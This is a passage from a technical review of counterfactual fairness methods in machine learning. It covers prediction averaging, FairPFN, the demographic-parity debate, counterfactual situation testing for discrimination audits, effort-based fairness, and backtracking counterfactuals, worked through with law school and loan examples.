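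The method also works when only some effects of A are unfair. If the school regards the path through grades as fair, it keeps the applicant's 3.1 as an input. With grades held at 3.1, the counterfactual test score is 36, so the predictor receives 34.5, the average of 33 and 36.

### Combining predictions

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, leave the features alone and average the outputs. Let φ be any predictor that uses X and A, and let x' be the person's counterfactual features under the other attribute value a'. The combined prediction is

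P(A = a) φ(x, a) + P(A = a') φ(x', a')

Each weight is the share of the population with that attribute value. With equal groups, the attribute-blind predictor's outputs of 3.20 for A = 1 and 3.71 for A = 0 average to 3.455. If 20% of people have A = 1, the result is 0.2 × 3.20 + 0.8 × 3.71 = 3.61. Either result would be the same if the applicant had A = 0. The weights must be tied to the attribute values because giving 70% to the prediction for the applicant's actual attribute would produce 3.35 if A = 1 and 3.56 if A = 0.

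Zhou and colleagues prove that no counterfactually fair predictor is more accurate on average than this one if φ is the best unrestricted predictor, U is independent of A, and A and X determine U. A fair predictor must give a person and their counterfactual version the same value, so it can depend only on U. The best prediction of Y from U under squared error is E[Y | U]. Because U is independent of A, this is the average, weighted by group size, of E[Y | U, A = 0] and E[Y | U, A = 1], which are the best predictions for the person's actual and counterfactual features.

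The same argument shows that the optimum is the regression of Y on the noise, which FairLearning estimates. The practical advantage of combining predictions is that the analyst can use an existing model without retraining it.

The proof also gives the price of fairness. For squared error with a binary A, even the best fair predictor is worse than the best unrestricted one by

p(1 − p) × the average of (E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²

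where p is the share of people with A = 1. If students with the same noise differ by 0.5 in their first-year averages because of A, and the groups are equal in size, the cost is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. In the law school results, the squared error rose from 0.762 with all features to 0.843 with residuals, an increase of 0.081. If both predictors were close to the best possible, little of that was avoidable.

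Errors in the counterfactual features make the combined prediction unfair. Zhou and colleagues show that if φ changes by at most K per unit change in the features, and every counterfactual is within ε of the truth, the average unfairness is at most Kε. For example, if a predictor adds 0.5 per grade point and the counterfactual grade averages are wrong by up to 0.1, changing A moves the prediction by at most 0.05.

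Estimated counterfactuals can also fall in regions where φ was trained on few real people and predicts badly. Zhou and colleagues therefore add the counterfactual records to the training data, labeling each with the person's actual outcome. On a simulated version of the law school data with sex as the protected attribute, this gave lower error and less unfairness than training on noise alone or mixing the features.

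### Adding errors to the noise

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) tested how small errors in the recovered noise affect these predictors, using prediction intervals. Conformal prediction turns a single prediction into an interval that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, here 90%, based on the size of the predictor's errors on held-out people. The paper measured unfairness as the share of the combined range of a person's actual and counterfactual intervals that lies in only one of them. This share is 0 if the intervals are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

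They fitted a causal model to the law school data, with race as the protected attribute, and treated it as the truth. They then repeated the test after adding random, normally distributed errors to the noise terms:

| Predictor | Mean squared error | Unfairness, exact noise | Unfairness, errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.758 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Noise only | 0.829 | 0 | 0.055 |
| Mixed features | 0.827 | 0 | 0.029 |
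| Combined predictions | 0.828 | 0 | 0.037 |

The three fair predictors are almost equally accurate, which fits the argument that they use the same information. The choice of predictor mattered more on simulated data with a nonlinear causal model, where the noise-only predictor had a squared error of 1.112, compared with 0.832 for mixed features and 0.826 for combined predictions. The gap probably arose because all the underlying predictors were linear.

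Unfairness grew with the size of the added errors but stayed well below that of the ordinary predictor. The noise-only predictor worsened most on the law school data and in both simulations.

These results are encouraging only for random errors, which differ from person to person and average out. The test did not include errors shared by a whole group, such as those a hidden common cause produces.

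Guldogan and colleagues also propose a way to make the interval fair without changing the predictor. For each possible outcome y, they average its distances from the actual and counterfactual predictions, and include y in the interval if the average is below a threshold. With predictions of 3.20 and 3.71, this gives an interval centred on 3.455 in both worlds, provided the threshold is above 0.255. On the law school data, the intervals were 3.11 wide on average, compared with about 2.97 for the three fair predictors. The underlying predictions stay accurate but unfair, since they change by 0.72 on average when race changes. To be fair, a school using this method would have to base its decisions on the interval alone.

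### Training against several causal models

The analyst may have two or three plausible causal models and no way to choose between them. Demanding exact fairness under all of them usually leaves nothing useful. Suppose one model holds that A lowers grades by 0.4 and another that it lowers them by 0.3, with the rest of the gap due to a hidden cause. Consider predictors of the form

Ŷ = w(G + cA)

Changing A from 1 to 0 moves the prediction by w(0.4 − c) under the first model and w(0.3 − c) under the second. Both changes are zero only if w = 0, in which case everyone gets the same prediction.

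Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, relax the requirement instead. A predictor is acceptable if changing A moves each person's prediction by at most ε under every model. In the example, setting c = 0.35, midway between the two models' values, makes the prediction move by 0.05w under either model, so a tolerance of ε = 0.02 allows w up to 0.4. When a model gives only a distribution over counterfactual features, the change must stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

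To train such a predictor, the analyst fits every candidate model and computes everyone's counterfactual features under each. The training then minimises

average prediction error + λ × (sum over models of the average excess)

where a person's excess is max(0, |change in prediction| − ε). Changes within the tolerance cost nothing. Russell and colleagues try several values of λ and keep the smallest that satisfies the requirement, because larger values reduce accuracy and can make the optimisation unstable.

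The candidate models can also represent disagreements about fairness. In the example of selecting students for an honours programme, someone who thinks hours of study are a fair basis for selection can supply a model in which those hours keep their actual value when race changes.

One of the paper's NIPS reviewers objected that the method still needs a finite list of fully specified models and asked where the list would come from. The checks in earlier sections can supply some candidates, such as additive and location-scale versions of the same equation, or several values for the average difference in noise between groups. The predictor has no guarantee under models outside the list.

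### FairPFN

FairPFN does not require the user to supply a causal model. Robertson and colleagues trained this neural network on data from about 1.5 million simulated causal models in which a binary protected attribute A could affect the features and the outcome. For each simulated person, they also calculated a fair outcome by deleting the arrows out of A and keeping the noise. The network learned to predict the fair outcomes from the biased data. The user provides a real dataset and specifies which column is the protected attribute, and the network makes its predictions without further training.

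On 600 simulated datasets, Robertson and colleagues compared FairPFN with several other methods, including a residual-based Level 3 predictor that received the true noise terms. They measured accuracy and the average effect of A on the predictions. On 40% of the datasets, no other method beat FairPFN on both measures. That is a good result for a method with no causal information, although an average effect of zero can result from individual effects that cancel out. A baseline that averaged actual and counterfactual predictions was more accurate than the predictor that used only the noise terms, as in the simulations with combined predictions.

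In tests on real data, changing the protected attribute altered no individual's predicted probability by more than 0.05 on the law school data or 0.2 on the Adult census data. FairPFN's law school predictions correlated with the recovered noise in grades and test scores about as strongly as the residual-based predictor's did, even though the network never received that noise. However, the counterfactuals in these tests came from causal graphs that the researchers assumed, so the results show agreement with those models but can't establish that the models are right.

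FairPFN also has the identification problem. When several causal models fit a dataset equally well, its answer depends on which kinds of model were common in the simulations used to train it. It handles only one binary protected attribute at a time. When that attribute was race in the law school data, FairPFN's predictions were more strongly related to sex than the ordinary predictor's were. It also assumes that the protected attribute has no causes. In simulations that broke this assumption, it behaved like an ordinary classifier and so provided no fairness protection.

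### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

A predictor that uses only noise independent of A satisfies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity amount to the same thing. They prove that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the unobserved variables are independent of the protected attribute.

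Silva points out that a counterfactually fair predictor may also use observed features that A does not affect, and these can differ between groups. For example, in a model where A does not affect the neighbourhood where an applicant's parents lived, a predictor based on that neighbourhood would be counterfactually fair, but it would violate demographic parity if neighbourhoods differ by race.

Even when the additive-noise model is correct, a predictor can give both groups the same distribution of predictions without being counterfactually fair. For example, a predictor could return Û for people with A = 0 and −Û for people with A = 1. If the noise is normal with mean zero, the predictions have the same distribution in both groups. But an applicant with A = 1 and noise of 0.3 receives −0.3, and would have received 0.3 with A = 0.

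Rosenblatt and Witter nevertheless prove that a predictor that satisfies demographic parity can "trivially" be turned into a counterfactually fair one. They take the predictor's output, call it the person's latent variable, and define a new predictor that returns this variable unchanged. Demographic parity makes the latent variable independent of A. Changing A does not affect the latent variable in the causal model they have constructed, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

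Silva replies that the proof wrongly treats a mathematical construct as a cause. A number did not help produce the applicant's grades just because it is called a latent variable. In the example above, under the construction, −0.3 would be the applicant's fixed latent quality, even though the applicant's noise is 0.3 and the original predictor would have returned 0.3 if A had been 0.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that other researchers had already shown that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone specifies the causal model. They say their own result covers the case in which they may choose the model. Their result therefore does not apply to an audit. An auditor wants to know what would have happened to real applicants, so they cannot pick a causal model because it makes the predictor look fair.

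Silva's own counterexample does not need an odd predictor. Take the standardised grade average,

Ŷ = (G − μ_A)/σ_A

where μ_A and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation in the person's group. If grades are normal in both groups, this satisfies demographic parity. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the applicant scores 0.75. But, as in the earlier rotation example, the same data allow any correlation between the grades people would get under the two values of A. If the correlation is 0.5, the applicant's score would average 0.375 after a change in A. It is certain to stay at 0.75 only if the correlation is 1, which an additive-noise model assumes.

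Rosenblatt and Witter recommend a simple algorithm that relies on the same assumption. It shifts and rescales possibly unfair scores within each group so that every group has the same mean and spread. In their experiments, this algorithm and a similar one did better than the three levels of Kusner and colleagues on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva objects that the "Level 1" in these experiments was fairness through unawareness, which Kusner and colleagues had criticised, and that the experiments did not separate the definition of fairness from errors in the causal models.

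The algorithm removes the 0.51 gap between the groups from the attribute-blind predictor and leaves a rescaled version of 0.9U_G + 0.05U_L. This is a function of the noise and is counterfactually fair in the worked example, even though the algorithm does not explicitly use the noise. The algorithm would give the same scores if changing A reversed people's ranks, but those scores would then be counterfactually unfair to almost everyone.

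## Auditing individual decisions with counterfactual applicants

Suppose a bank or law school already has a model in use, and an applicant it rejected suspects discrimination. An auditor can use the applicant's recovered noise to construct a comparison person, namely the same applicant under the other value of A. The audit has four steps:

1. Recover the applicant's noise.
2. Change A and compute the counterfactual features.
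3. Run the model on the actual and the counterfactual features, changing A as well if the model takes it as an input.
4. Decide how large a difference between the two results counts as evidence of discrimination.

For the applicant in the worked example, the first two steps change a grade average of 3.1 and a test score of 33 to 3.5 and 39.2. The attribute-blind predictor from the previous section then returns 3.20 for the actual applicant and 3.71 for the counterfactual one. If the school admits everyone above 3.5, changing A changes the decision. If the cut-off is 3.0 or 4.0, the decision stays the same despite the same gap of 0.51 between the predictions. An auditor should therefore record the predictions as well as the decisions. If abduction gives a distribution over the noise, the auditor can repeat steps 2 and 3 for many draws and report how often the decision changes.

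### Comparing groups of similar people

A single comparison may reflect a quirk of one record, and courts often ask for statistical evidence. Situation testing, a data method modelled on a legal technique of the same name, looks for a pattern across similar people. It finds the k people most similar to the complainant in her own group and the k most similar in the other group, then compares the rejection rates of these two sets. It measures similarity by dividing the difference in each numerical feature by that feature's range and averaging the results.

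Ordinary situation testing compares a woman with men who have the same finances. But if being a woman lowered her salary, then as a man she would have earned more than they do. Alvarez and Ruggieri's counterfactual situation testing therefore compares her with men whose features are close to those she would have had as a man. It still compares her with women whose features are close to her actual ones. In 2025 they published an extended version with new experiments.

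Their main example is a simulated bank with 5,000 loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. The bank approves a loan if

salary + 5 × account balance > 225,000

The bank does not use sex in its decisions, but in the simulation being a woman lowers both salary and balance. One rejected woman has a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,948. Her male counterfactual has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852, so the method compares her with men who have similar figures to the counterfactual, rather than with men earning 35,000.

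She illustrates the search, but her complaint would fail because the bank would reject both her and her counterfactual. Under the bank's rule, she scores 74,740 and her counterfactual scores 120,056. The men near her counterfactual would not get loans either. A man earning 50,000 would need a balance of 35,000, but in this simulation men with that income have about 15,000.

The choice of which men to compare a woman with matters more for women closer to the cut-off. With k = 15, counterfactual situation testing flagged 233 women whom the ordinary method did not. For each of these women, the bank had rejected an average of 13.7 of the 15 women most like her and 14.8 of the 15 men with similar finances, but only 0.8 of the 15 men near her counterfactual. The ordinary comparison therefore suggests that the bank treated these women slightly better than men.

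### A penalty that varies between women

The simulation also contains a difficulty for noise recovery. Its salary equation is

salary = U − 1,500 × N × A

where A = 1 for women and N is a random count that averages 10. The average penalty is 15,000, but it varies between women with a standard deviation of about 4,700. The equation therefore has two noise terms, U and N, and is not an additive-noise model.

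In an appendix, Alvarez and Ruggieri recover noise by subtracting the fitted function, but they do not explain how they handle N. They appear to have added back one estimated average, because the counterfactual salary is 15,796 above the actual one, which is close to the average penalty but not a multiple of 1,500. An exact calculation gives 50,000, because men's salaries in the simulation are multiples of 10,000 and the only plausible way for a woman to earn 35,000 is to lose 15,000 from 50,000.

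The error for this woman is small because her penalty happened to be average. Another woman, with a salary of 72,000 and a balance of 21,400, lost 18,000 in salary and an average amount in balance. Her true counterfactual has a salary of 90,000, a balance of 28,000 and a score of 230,000, which is enough for a loan. Adding back the average salary penalty of 15,000 instead gives a salary of 87,000, a balance of 27,100 and a score of 222,500. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the bank would have rejected her even if she were a man.

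Residual checks would probably not reveal the problem, because the random penalty makes the spread of women's salaries only about 1% larger than men's. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the total number of cases, but an individual complaint depends on one woman's penalty. Alvarez and Ruggieri also tried drawing the noise from a distribution and report that this did not change their results.

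### How many cases each method finds

The second experiment uses the law school data and an admission rule that Alvarez and Ruggieri invented. The rule gives grades a weight of 0.6 and the test score a weight of 0.4, with a cut-off based on the typical entrant to a top school. Only 505 of the 21,790 students pass. Despite its lower weight, the test score affects the result far more than grades do, because it goes up to 48 and grades only go up to 4.

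The table gives the number of people each method flagged, with statistically significant cases in brackets. The plain counterfactual check flags anyone the model rejects but whose counterfactual it accepts. Its significant cases are those where the surrounding groups also differ significantly.

| Audit | k | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing | Plain counterfactual check |
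|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, women | 15 | 55 (44) | 288 (272) | 376 (241) |
| Loans, women | 250 | 204 (148) | 534 (519) | 376 (352) |
| Law school, non-white students | 15 | 33 (28) | 256 (244) | 231 (190) |
| Law school, non-white students | 250 | 78 (61) | 503 (494) | 231 (231) |
| Law school, women | 15 | 77 (57) | 78 (43) | 56 (20) |
| Law school, women | 250 | 484 (366) | 493 (341) | 56 (32) |

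Using the counterfactual makes a large difference for loans and for race, but not for sex in the law school data. For sex, the ordinary method found more significant cases at both values of k, but fewer at the three values between them. Sex has almost no effect on grades or test scores in the fitted model, so a woman's counterfactual is nearly identical to her and both methods compare her with mostly the same men.

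The number of cases rises with k partly because the groups become less similar to the complainant. If k were large enough to include everyone, each person's result would be the difference between the two groups' overall rejection rates. An audit with a very large k is therefore a test of demographic parity, even if it reports a result for each person. Legal situation tests commonly use about 30 comparisons.

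Alvarez and Ruggieri also run a version that adds the complainant and her counterfactual to their respective groups. For loans with k = 15, it flags all 376 women from the plain check and 44 more. They present these 44 cases as discrimination by a model that is counterfactually fair to the women, but the bank had approved all of them. The women's comparison groups of men, which include the counterfactual, contain no rejections, and the plain check would have flagged any of these women whom the bank had rejected. An approved applicant has no rejection to contest, but her case shows that the bank often rejects women very similar to her, so an auditor should report such cases separately.

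The same method can test for discrimination at the intersection of race and sex. With k = 15, it flagged 8 non-white women when it required separate findings for race and for sex, but 130 when it treated being a non-white woman as a single attribute. Among the women flagged only by the second approach, changing race alone cut the average rejection rate from 93% to 23%, while changing sex alone cut it from 96% to 94%. A woman in this group could fail to prove sex discrimination and so lose a claim that required proof of both race and sex discrimination.

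### Confidence intervals for individual claims

Let p₁ be the rejection rate among the women near the complainant and p₀ the rate among the men near her counterfactual. At the 5% significance level, the lower confidence limit for the difference is

p₁ − p₀ − 1.645 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀))/k]

with k + 1 in place of k if the groups include the complainant and her counterfactual. The claim is significant if this limit exceeds the difference that the auditor is prepared to tolerate, which Alvarez and Ruggieri usually set at zero.

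Two cases from the loan data show how the interval changes the result of a plain check. In both, the bank rejected a woman but would have approved her male counterfactual. In the first case, it rejected 9 of the 16 women and none of the 16 men, a difference of 0.56 with a lower limit of 0.36. In the second, it rejected all 16 women and 15 of the 16 men, and the only man approved was the counterfactual. The difference is 0.06 with a lower limit of −0.04, so the claim is not significant.

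The tolerance has to suit the group size. Raising it from 0 to 0.05 changed none of the loan counts at k = 15, because a difference of one person in 15 is more than 0.05. At k = 30, in the version that includes the counterfactual, the same change reduced the number of flagged women from 434 to 309. The 125 women no longer flagged had each been flagged because of a difference of one person.

This interval can be too narrow. If the bank rejects every woman in one group and no man in the other, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even with only 15 comparisons. Alvarez and Ruggieri point to exact methods for small groups. They adjust the significance level when they test one person for two protected attributes, but not for the number of people tested, so an audit of thousands of applicants can produce many false alarms.

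A larger omission is that the formula treats the counterfactual features as known. In the example of the woman who lost 18,000, the auditor would search around the wrong salary, and adding more men with salaries near that figure would not correct the error. Repeating the comparison with equations refitted to resampled data would account for fitting errors, but accounting for errors in the causal graph requires changing the graph.

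### Repeating the audit under different graphs

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* automates this by inferring many graphs from resampled data, within limits that the auditor sets. It keeps every version of a graph that fits the data equally well and counts how many of the model's decisions change under each.

The main result is a switch rate, the share of people with a negative prediction who would have had a positive one after a change in A. The paper reports its average across graphs and the range that covers 95% of them. For a logistic regression on simulated data, the results depended heavily on what the auditor assumed:

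| Assumption | Average switch rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0 to 0.60 |
| A comes before both features | 0.58 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| A does not affect the first feature | 0.004 | 0 to 0.07 |
| A does not affect the second feature | 0.18 | 0 to 0.59 |

With no assumptions, some graphs make A an effect of the features, so changing A changes no decisions. The average of 0.21 mixes those graphs with others in which most decisions change, so it describes neither kind well. It also weights every graph equally, so a resample compatible with six graphs counts six times as much as a resample compatible with one.

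The range in the third row is narrow because of the assumption, so an auditor who was wrong about the first feature would clear the model with great confidence.

The paper also audits models trained on the COMPAS criminal records and the Adult census data. For COMPAS, the researchers required race, age and sex to come before the other features. Changing white defendants' race to African-American switched 26.5% of the logistic regression's predictions from no reoffending to reoffending (range 24.5% to 29.1%), where the percentage is of those initially predicted not to reoffend. Rho and colleagues found zero effect of race on a different predictor, the COMPAS score itself, but their graph alone guaranteed this result.

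The audit's conclusion for the Adult data depended on what the researchers assumed about the causal order. With no assumptions, it suggested no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. When they required sex, race, age and native country to come first in the order, it found unfairness to women with high confidence. It would be useful to know how often individual graphs gave opposite results, but the paper does not report this. For a single complainant, the natural figure to report is the number of plausible graphs under which the model would have approved the counterfactual version of her.

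Disagreement about the graph does not reliably predict disagreement about the verdict. The paper scores graph disagreement from 0, when every graph has the same arrows, to 1, when each arrow appears in half of the graphs. In the Adult audit, the ordering raised this score from 0.50 to 0.67, yet most switch rates became more certain. Some arrows hardly affect the model's decisions, so disagreement about them matters little.

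### Comparing the effort needed for approval

Comparing only the decisions treats two rejected applicants alike, however far each is from approval. The woman with a salary of 35,000 and her counterfactual are both rejected, but her score is 150,260 below the bank's cut-off and her counterfactual's is 104,944 below. In the simulation, each extra unit of salary also adds 0.3 to the balance, so it raises the score by 2.5 in total. She would therefore need to earn about 60,100 more to get the loan, while her counterfactual would need about 42,000 more.

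Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, develop a general measure of this kind. They define a rejected applicant's effort as the smallest weighted total of changes that would lead to approval. To calculate this total, they square each change, multiply the square by a weight for how hard that feature is to change, add the results and take the square root. A feature that the applicant cannot change gets a very large weight. In the causal version, the total includes only the changes applicants make directly, not the further changes that follow from them.

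Most of the paper compares average effort between groups, but an appendix compares each rejected applicant with a counterfactual twin of the other sex who has the same noise terms. It measures unfairness as the average absolute difference in effort between applicant and twin.

For a logistic regression, and ignoring limits on what applicants can change, the causal effort is

(required score − actual score) / D

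where scores are log-odds and D depends on the model's coefficients, the weights and the effects of features on one another. D is the same for everyone. With linear equations and additive noise, changing sex also shifts every woman's score by the same amount, so the effort gap is the same for every woman whose twin the model also rejects. Changing the weights makes all the gaps larger or smaller but cannot change which twin has further to go. In this case effort is the difference in scores on another scale. It can reveal more when the model is nonlinear or when some changes must be whole numbers, such as adding a second borrower.

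Fang and colleagues tested the measure on 9,195 US mortgages from 2018, linking one dataset that records borrowers' sex to another that records repayment. Even when a model approved women and men at equal rates, the rejected women were further from approval on average. Retraining the model with a penalty on the gap between twins reduced that gap by 90%, and doubling the penalty weight raised the reduction to 99.7%. The model's ability to rank borrowers by risk hardly changed.

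The appendix gives only these percentages, not the size of the original gap, so readers cannot tell whether sex had made much difference to anyone. The twins also come from a single estimated graph. The data contain only loans that lenders had granted, so "rejected" means that the model predicted a default. The model was correct about 72% of the time in a sample where 93% of borrowers avoided default, so most of the people it rejected had avoided default.

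Fang and colleagues do not treat an effort gap as proof of unfairness, because people in one group may be further from approval for reasons related to repayment. Comparing twins rules out reasons that sex does not affect, but only if the causal model is right.

### What an audit report should disclose

Another auditor should be able to reproduce the finding, and the bank and the complainant should each be able to identify the assumption they dispute. For the audits described here, that requires at least the following:

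- **The decision.** The report should identify the version of the model, its inputs and its cut-off. The auditor must have been able to run that version on invented applicants.
- **The data.** Readers need to know who is in the dataset, how they got there and how the auditor coded the protected attribute. If "rejected" means a prediction and not a lender's decision, the report should say so.
- **The graph.** The report should name whoever drew it, give a reason for each missing arrow and state the verdict under any rival graphs.
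- **The noise.** This includes the fitted equations, the method of recovery, the results of the residual checks and the treatment of any second noise term, such as the varying salary penalty. If the auditor used random draws, the report should give their number and the seed.
- **The complainant's own figures.** She should see her recovered noise and her counterfactual features. She may know that a low salary reflects a career break that the model has counted as noise.
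- **The comparison.** The report should state k, the measure of similarity, the tolerance, the significance level, the number of people tested and whether the groups include the complainant and her counterfactual. It is best to fix these before seeing any results.
- **The costs.** An audit of effort should list the weights and the features that it treats as changeable.

The auditor should also publish the code, because papers contain errors. The 2023 version of counterfactual situation testing printed a minus sign instead of a plus sign in the confidence interval, although the code was correct. The 2025 version gives the example woman's balance as 7,048 in one place and 7,948 in another, and only the second figure fits her counterfactual. It also gives loan approval rates of 13.5% for women and 40% for men, but these are the approved women and men as shares of all applicants. The rates within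 each group are about 39% and 61%. For the Adult data, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* lists 29 distinct results from an algorithm that ran only 10 times.

Alvarez and Ruggieri designed their method for cases of indirect discrimination under EU law, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. They describe its output as prima facie evidence, so even a reproducible finding does not settle a legal claim. A bank can answer it by showing that it needs to consider salary and account balance to judge whether an applicant can repay.

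## What the noise stands for, and whether to hold it fixed

The applicant in the worked example scored 1.2 points higher on the test than the fitted equation predicts for someone with the same grades and value of A. Readers may be inclined to interpret those points as ability or merit. Alvarez and Ruggieri encourage a similar interpretation when they describe the counterfactual as an adjustment for effort. If women have to work harder than men to reach a given salary, a woman's male counterfactual should earn more than she does.

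But a residual contains everything the equation leaves out. The 1.2 points could come from aptitude, a coaching course, a good night's sleep, lucky guesses or a marking error, and subtraction gives the same number in every case.

### Rewarding a residual

Suppose the noise in test scores is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts: lasting preparation, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and test-day luck, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Their sum has a standard deviation of 3.9, as before. Preparation accounts for 55% of the variance and so, on average, for 55% of an applicant's residual. For applicants with a residual of 7.8, an average of about 4.3 points comes from preparation and 3.5 from luck. If a school gave these applicants scholarships and then asked them to retake the test, their average residual would fall to about 4.3.

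A school that trains a predictor of first-year grades on the residuals partly corrects for this. If test-day luck is unrelated to later grades, least squares gives each point of the residual 55% of the weight that a point of preparation should get. The predictions are then right on average for applicants with a given residual, but lucky applicants still get too much credit and unlucky ones too little.

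The correction can also be wrong for a whole group. Suppose preparation accounts for 70% of the variance when A = 0 and 40% when A = 1, while the total is the same in both groups. The residuals then have identical distributions, so they pass every comparison between the groups. Yet a residual of 7.8 reflects 5.5 points of preparation in one group and 3.1 in the other. Scores from a second sitting would help, because the correlation between people's two residuals estimates the share due to preparation. (People who retake a test are not a random sample, so the estimate is rough.)

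Some lasting causes of a high score deserve no more reward than luck does. If a coaching course adds 3 points and only wealthy families can afford it, coached applicants have residuals 3 points higher than they would without it. Subtracting group averages removes the average gap between groups that comes from different rates of coaching, but coached applicants keep their advantage over others in their own group. A predictor can therefore be counterfactually fair with respect to race and still reward family wealth.

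### Replaying luck or drawing it afresh

The standard method holds all of a person's noise fixed, so it assumes that this applicant would have had the same lucky test day if A had been 0. The alternative is to keep the lasting part of the noise and redraw the luck.

Suppose we knew that the applicant's 1.2 points consisted of −1.0 for preparation and 2.2 for luck. The two methods give these test scores:

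| | A = 1 | A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Luck replayed | 33 | 39.2 |
| Luck redrawn (average) | 30.8 | 37.0 |

The analyst has to redraw the luck for both values of A. Comparing the actual score of 33 with the redrawn average of 37.0 would give an effect of 4 points instead of 6.2, because that difference would include both the effect of A and the loss of the applicant's luck.

The choice can decide whether a complaint succeeds. If the school admits everyone who scores above 38, replaying the luck implies that the applicant would have got in if A had been 0. Redrawing it gives them a 35% chance when A = 0 and less than 1% when A = 1. Replaying fits a complaint about what happened on one particular day, while redrawing is better suited to a school that wants to know how its rule generally treats people with this applicant's preparation.

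In practice, nobody can split one person's residual exactly. An analyst who knows only that preparation accounts for 55% of the variance can carry over 55% of the residual on average, which gives a mean counterfactual score of 38 + 0.55 × 1.2 ≈ 38.7. This is equivalent to setting the correlation to 0.55 in Bodik's method.

### Equal predictions at each level of ability

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* uses the redrawing approach. In its main example, a student's gender and ability affect coursework, which affects the next year's grade. Other influences on coursework, such as a distracting neighbour, count as noise. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst recovers the student's ability V, changes the gender A, draws new coursework from the distribution for students of the other gender with the same ability, and runs the predictor on the new coursework.

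Under this approach, a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when, for every ability level v and every pair of groups a and a',

distribution of Ŷ given V = v and A = a  =  distribution of Ŷ given V = v and A = a'

When the analyst redraws the coursework, the counterfactual predictions for a student with ability v have the same distribution as the predictions for real students with ability v in the other group. Counterfactual fairness therefore reduces to demographic parity between groups of real students at each ability level, which is stricter than parity overall.

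Anyone who knows V can check this condition in data, without assuming that a person's luck would have carried over from one value of A to the other. But the condition also permits some predictors that replaying the noise would show to be unfair. For example, a predictor could add 0.1 for each point of luck when A = 0 and subtract 0.1 when A = 1, much like the earlier predictor that returned Û for one group and −Û for the other. Our applicant, with 2.2 points of luck, would lose 0.22 but would have gained 0.22 if A had been 0.

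The result depends on the assumption that A and the features determine ability exactly. The paper defends this by arguing that homework and class participation are highly informative about ability, but highly informative features can still leave some uncertainty. A single test score cannot separate ability from luck. In the Level 2 example for the law school data, two scores reduced the standard deviation of an applicant's knowledge only from 1 to 0.78. The paper's simulated data avoid this problem because they include ability among the features.

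The law school results depend heavily on how ability is estimated. When the researchers estimated it with the Level 2 model, their method reduced unfairness to 0.9% of the original predictor's level and raised the typical error by 5%. When they used a variational autoencoder instead, unfairness fell only to 20% of the original level. A rival method that enforces overall demographic parity cut unfairness to 9% of the original level under the first estimate but raised it to nearly 17 times that level under the second. The increase is probably so large because the original predictor was already almost fair under the second estimate. An auditor could therefore approve or reject the same method depending on how they estimated ability.

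Even when ability is known perfectly, the most accurate fair predictor still gives luckier students higher predictions. It finds the percentile of a student's original prediction among people with the same ability and A, then averages the groups' predictions at that percentile. Our applicant's luck of 2.2 points is at about the 80th percentile. With equal groups and the earlier attribute-blind predictor, the fair prediction is 3.455, which matches the result of combining factual and counterfactual predictions. With average luck, it would have been 3.345. Redrawing the noise makes luck count equally in both groups, but a school that doesn't want luck to count at all has to base its predictions on ability alone. In the law school experiment, doing so raised the typical error by 9% instead of 5%.

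### Changing the noise and keeping the equations

Every method so far changes A by replacing its equation. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and instead changes the noise values to ones that would have produced the hypothetical situation. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) give this idea a general mathematical form in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*. They cite psychological research showing that people reason in both ways, depending on context.

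Their example has three variables:

X = U_X

Y = X + U_Y

Z = X + Y + U_Z

The observed values are 1, 2 and 2, so the noise values are 1, 1 and −1. What if Y had been 3? An intervention sets Y to 3, leaves X at 1 and gives Z = 3. Backtracking has many possible answers:

| Change in the noise | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| U_Y rises to 2 | 1 | 3 |
| U_X rises to 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both rise to 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

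The analyst chooses among the new sets of noise values by specifying how likely each is given the old set, usually favouring small changes. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, 2026) points out that data do not generally determine how likely each set is. It proposes that the analyst also name the noise terms that may change and hold the others at their actual values. Otherwise, irrelevant terms can change too, which makes the answer less precise. However, allowing too few terms to change can make the hypothetical situation impossible.

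Their framework covers both holding the noise fixed and redrawing it. In the worked example, A has no causes in the model, so its equation is A = U_A. If only U_A may change, backtracking gives the usual counterfactual features, 3.5 and 39.2. If test-day luck may also change, and its new value does not depend on the old one, backtracking gives the version with luck redrawn. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proves more generally that when the equations are invertible, as additive ones are, interventional counterfactuals are a special case of backtracking ones.

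The two approaches can give different answers when A has causes in the model. Suppose the model includes the parents' neighbourhood as a cause of both A and grades. An intervention on A does not change the neighbourhood. Under backtracking, the different value of A may result from a different neighbourhood, which would also change the applicant's grades.

### Choosing which effects to remove

The counterfactual score of 39.2 removes every effect of A on the test. But a school might consider grades a legitimate basis for admission, whatever caused them, and want to remove only A's direct effect on the test. It would then keep the grade average at 3.1, which gives the test score of 36.0 found earlier.

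This is path-specific fairness, which requires the analyst to sort the causal paths from A to the prediction into fair and unfair ones. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017), Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of A along the unfair paths. They fit a model to the data as closely as possible while keeping the average of that effect within chosen limits. Because the limits apply to an average, opposite effects on different people can cancel out.

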